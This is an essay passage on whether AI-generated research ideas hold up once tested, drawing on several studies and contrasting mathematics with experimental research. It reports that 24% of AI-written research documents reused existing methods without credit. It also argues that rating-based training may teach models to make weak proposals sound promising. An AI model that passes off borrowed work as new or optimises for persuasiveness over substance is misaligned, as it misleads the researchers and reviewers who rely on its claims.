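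In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned research proposals written by AI and by people to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then rated the papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on every main measure, including novelty and excitement. The AI's original lead disappeared, and people's ideas scored higher on many measures.

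The later ratings are much better evidence than the first, because the reviewers could see what each idea led to. They also show that the first ratings partly measured how good a proposal sounded. A language model trained to write answers that people rate highly may be particularly good at making proposals sound promising. The trial was small, though, and tested a 2024 system in one branch of computer science.

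Experts can also mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 50 AI-written research documents to 13 experts and asked them to look for the sources. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledging it. Reviewers who rate many proposals rarely search that hard. The borrowed methods resemble the Erdős solutions that turned out to be in old papers, except that new names for the same steps can hide the source of a research proposal.

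In a 2026 survey, 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas. A sample that large makes the average rating more precise, but the ratings are still opinions about ideas that nobody has tried.

In a study from November 2026, 900 AI agents in 35 simulated laboratories carried out research as well as proposing it. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), their research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts, and the agents still needed human guidance. These results reverse the first ratings from 2024, when AI ideas scored higher than people's for novelty and slightly lower for feasibility. One possible reason is that a single surprising proposal can impress a reviewer, while counting concepts across a large body of work also reveals repetition.

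### Why mathematics looks different

The systems that proved theorems in late 2026 were much more capable than the one that wrote research proposals in 2024, but the 900-agent study suggests that the systems' age does not fully explain the difference in results. The way people select results also matters. The public sees a model's successful proofs and few of its failed attempts, whereas Si and colleagues averaged over all the ideas in each group. Suppose a model produces one excellent idea in every thousand. In mathematics, a proof checker can find it automatically. But if each idea takes 100 hours to test, finding it could take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

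Quick checking also helps during training. Developers can reward a model whenever its proof passes, and repeat this millions of times. They cannot do the same for an experiment that takes months, so they may have to reward whatever a person or another model finds convincing. That would teach a model to write persuasive proposals, which is consistent with the drop in ratings of the AI's ideas once people had tried them.

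The tasks also differ in whether the question is already chosen. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians had long agreed that proving it would be important. A researcher who writes a proposal has to choose the question, and may find a sound answer to one that nobody cares about. Moshkovitz imagines that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI can help to check and carry out. People would then still choose many of the questions.

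"New" has different meanings in these comparisons. A theorem can be a new result even if its proof uses only old concepts, whereas the 900-agent study looked for new concepts.
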